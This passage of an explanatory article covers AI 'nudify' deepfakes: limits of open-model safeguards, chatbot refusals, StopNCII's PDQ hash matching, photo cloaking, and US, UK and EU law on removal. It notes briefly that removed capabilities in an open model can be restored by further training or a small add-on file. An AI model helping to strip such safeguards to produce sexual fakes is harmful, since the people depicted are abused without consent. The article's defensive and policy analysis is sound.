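The developer of an open model can add safeguards to it only before releasing it. Leaving sexual pictures out of the training data makes the model worse at drawing naked bodies, and researchers have developed ways to remove a concept after training, such as *ForceForget*. But anyone who has the model can train it further, and a small add-on file may be enough to restore what the developer removed. These measures therefore make abuse take more work but do not prevent it.

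Governments and companies can pressure the businesses that nudify services depend on, such as app stores, advertising networks, web hosts and payment companies. Civitai's experience suggests that payment companies can influence a site that wants to accept card payments. They have much less influence over someone running a free model on their own computer.

Refusals by the large chatbots are still useful. Many people who used Grok at New Year were replying to a photo in their feed, and AI Forensics found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts. A user who has to find a nudify site, pay it and upload the photo has more chances to reconsider. CIR notes that ChatGPT and Google's generator, which had basic safeguards, had seen far less visible large-scale abuse. The comparison is imperfect because neither posts its pictures in a public thread, where abuse is easiest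 to see.

### Blocking copies of a known picture

Once a fake exists, a victim can use hash matching to stop it spreading. StopNCII, a free service run by the charity SWGfL, does this for adults. The victim selects the picture on her own phone or computer, where software computes a hash from it, and only the hash leaves the device. StopNCII passes the hash to participating companies, which compare it with the hashes of pictures on their services. According to AI Forensics, X uses StopNCII's hashes. Children can use a similar service from the American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

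For photos, StopNCII uses PDQ, a method that Meta developed. PDQ shrinks the picture to a small greyscale version and describes its broad pattern of light and dark with 256 numbers. It turns each number into a 1 if it is above the median and a 0 if it is not, which gives a string of 256 bits. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their hashes *a* and *b* differ:

$$d(a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^{256} |a_i - b_i|$$

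Meta suggests treating two pictures as copies if their hashes differ in 31 or fewer bits. If someone shrinks a fake picture of the dentist and saves it at lower quality, the new hash might differ from the original in 10 bits, so the two would match. Unrelated pictures typically differ in about 128 bits, because each bit agrees half the time by chance. A heavy crop or a mirror image can change enough bits to prevent a match.

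The threshold applies to pictures, not faces. The hash depends on the whole pattern of light and dark, so unlike with face matching, there is no obvious reason for it to work worse for Black women or the elderly. The victim also doesn't have to give anyone her ID or a face template, as she would with YouTube's tool.

Hash matching requires a copy of the fake, so a victim can't use it against one she has never seen. If someone makes another fake from the same photo, it will have a different hash. Hash matching is therefore most useful to someone whose blackmailer has sent her the fake as a threat, because she can register it before he posts it. It is of little use against a fake that stays in a group chat or appears on a site that doesn't take part in the matching scheme.

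### Cloaking one's own photos

People can also try to make their photos useless to a generator before they post them. Cloaking software adds a disturbance δ to a photo *x*, small enough that viewers don't notice it, and chooses the one that does most damage to a particular AI model:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i$$

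Here *L* measures the model's error and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. A larger ε protects better but leaves visible specks or smears on the picture. The software has to compute the disturbance using models its makers can study, so the method relies on other models making similar mistakes.

That reliance is a serious weakness, as Xiong and colleagues found with generators that need no fine-tuning. The disturbance may have no effect on a new generator, and by then the photo will already be online. Cloaking also doesn't protect older pictures, or those that friends and employers post. Whoever manages the website of the dentist's surgery would have to cloak her portrait there.

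The best evidence on whether cloaking works equally well for different demographic groups comes from software that hides faces from recognition systems, not from image generators. *Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems* (Rosenberg, Tang et al., 2023) found that this software protected minority groups less well. On one commercial recognition service, its average success rate differed between groups by as much as 20 percentage points. The paper traces the gap to face templates, which cluster by demographic group. Tools that disrupt generators often attack the component that encodes the photo, so they could have a similar gap, but the paper's findings don't establish that they do.

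### What the law requires

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate pictures of someone without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also remove copies of the picture, according to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guidance published by Hays Post as *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026).

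The Act's protection doesn't depend on fame. Playboy's notice to users, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images*, lists what a removal request must contain: a signature, enough information to find the picture, a brief good-faith statement that it was published without consent, and contact details. A private individual can supply all of this as easily as a celebrity can. But someone has to find the picture first, and a celebrity may have staff or a monitoring company to do that.

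The FTC enforces the removal duty. On 20 May 2026, Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invited victims to report platforms that miss the deadline. Neither mentions a case against a platform or gives the number of complaints, so there is little evidence yet of how well the duty works.

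The Act's definition of an intimate picture requires nudity or sexual conduct. Reuters noted that Grok's bikini pictures might fall outside it, and Indicator doubted that they would qualify for removal. The federal law that people most often cite against the pictures in the New Year scandal may therefore not cover most of them. Indicator also mentions an audit in which X consistently removed intimate pictures when victims complained under copyright law. That route may help a woman if the fake was made from her own selfie, but the photographer usually owns the copyright in a portrait.

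Minnesota has gone further and banned nudification technology itself. xAI sued in July 2026 to have the law blocked as unconstitutional.

British law covers more kinds of picture. According to CIR, the offence of sharing intimate images without consent extends to fakes that show someone in underwear or in transparent or wet clothing. A newer offence covers creating such a fake or asking for one, so it can apply even if nobody else sees the picture. In December 2025 the government announced plans to outlaw nudification tools.

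Regulating the companies has proved harder. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 and kept it open after X announced its restrictions. CIR pointed out that the Online Safety Act appeared to cover a generator built into a social network, but not the same generator on its own website. ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026) reports that Jess Asato, a Labour member of parliament, has sued xAI for invasion of privacy over fake bikini pictures of her. The News International's *UK lawmaker sues Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualised images* (2026) adds that she wants the High Court to order the company to prevent similar pictures. Such an order could help people who could never afford to sue.

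AI Forensics described a similar gap in the European Union in January 2026. Under the Digital Services Act, X had to assess and reduce the risks of having Grok on its network, but the Act did not cover Grok's own site and app. The AI Act required developers to mark synthetic pictures so that software could detect them, but marking does not stop sexual fakes. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalize sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but only when someone makes them accessible to the public. AI Forensics wants member states to drop that condition, which would bring EU law closer to Britain's.

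The protection a private individual gets thus depends on what the picture shows as well as where she lives.

| Fake picture of a real adult | Check for nudity or revealing clothes | US removal duty | British sharing offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude | Should refuse | Covered | Covered |
| In underwear | Should refuse | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Hijab removed, otherwise dressed | Likely to allow | Not covered | Not covered |
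| Teacher asleep beside a bottle | Likely to allow | Not covered | Not covered |

In the last two cases she may still be able to sue for defamation or invasion of privacy, as Asato and Al-Khatahtbeh are doing, but that takes money and usually a defendant she can identify. The charity SWGfL objects that even the better laws work too late. In a statement on its website, it wrote of X's January changes that "protection is still being delivered after the abuse has already occurred".

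### Parody, journalism and wrongful removal

Rules that cover every real person also cover presidents, so a generator that refuses to put any real person in a bikini blocks some legitimate mockery, such as a cartoon of a vain politician. The loss is small if the rule covers only sexualized images, because satirists can still put a politician in a clown suit, a prison cell or a nappy, and can draw the bikini by hand. A ban on depicting any real person would block far more, including nearly all political satire made with the tool and illustrations for history lessons and news articles. OpenAI dropped its block on public figures partly for those reasons.

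A harder objection is that a blanket refusal also blocks people who consent. Indicator noticed that much of the visible activity on X came from adult performers asking Grok to undress their own pictures, and a blanket refusal treats those requests as abuse. A company could let people prove that a photo shows them, for example with a selfie and a liveness check like the one Google uses for complaints. That would bring back face matching, but in its least troublesome form, since the software would compare two pictures at the person's request. Until a company builds such a check, refusing performers seems the lesser harm, because they can make and edit their own pictures with other tools, while a woman whose photo a stranger undresses has no comparable way to undo the harm.

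Critics of laws against nudification tools worry that the laws prohibit too much. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, has no sympathy for the apps or for Grok, but he considers Minnesota's law "ridiculously overbroad" and clearly unconstitutional. A general image editor can also undress people, so a ban on the technology could reach software with many lawful uses. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by targeting services designed or advertised for undressing people, and by punishing users for what they make. Such a law would cover nudify apps but leave it unclear what a general chatbot such as Grok must refuse.

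People could also use the removal duty against lawful pictures, such as erotic art or a genuine news photo of naked prisoners being abused. A platform has 48 hours to decide. It faces the FTC if it wrongly keeps a picture up, but the Act protects it if it takes down a lawful one in good faith, so its safest policy is to remove whatever anyone reports. The Act excludes matters of public concern from its criminal offence covering images of adults but not from the removal duty, and it gives the person who posted the picture no right of reply. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he intended to use the law himself.

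StopNCII never sees the pictures behind its hashes, so it can't tell whether a hash comes from a deepfake or a newspaper photo. If it shares the hash of a newspaper photo, every participating company may block that photo. A company can avoid this by having someone look at a matched picture before removing it for good.

These objections are strong reasons to change how removal works but weak reasons not to require it. Very little journalism or parody depends on a realistic nude picture of someone who has not agreed to it. A reported nude fake of a private individual almost certainly has no public value, and each day it stays online, more people can copy it. A platform could hide a reported picture at once, tell whoever posted it, and restore it if they show that it is lawful. Lawmakers could also penalize people who knowingly file false removal requests, as American copyright law already does.

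Wrongful removal is a greater danger if lawmakers extend the duty to remove pictures beyond intimate ones. A platform can usually tell whether a picture shows a naked person, but not whether a photo of a teacher asleep at his desk is real. A teacher who did fall asleep could have a true photo removed by calling it a fake, and someone who faked such a photo could pass it off as real.
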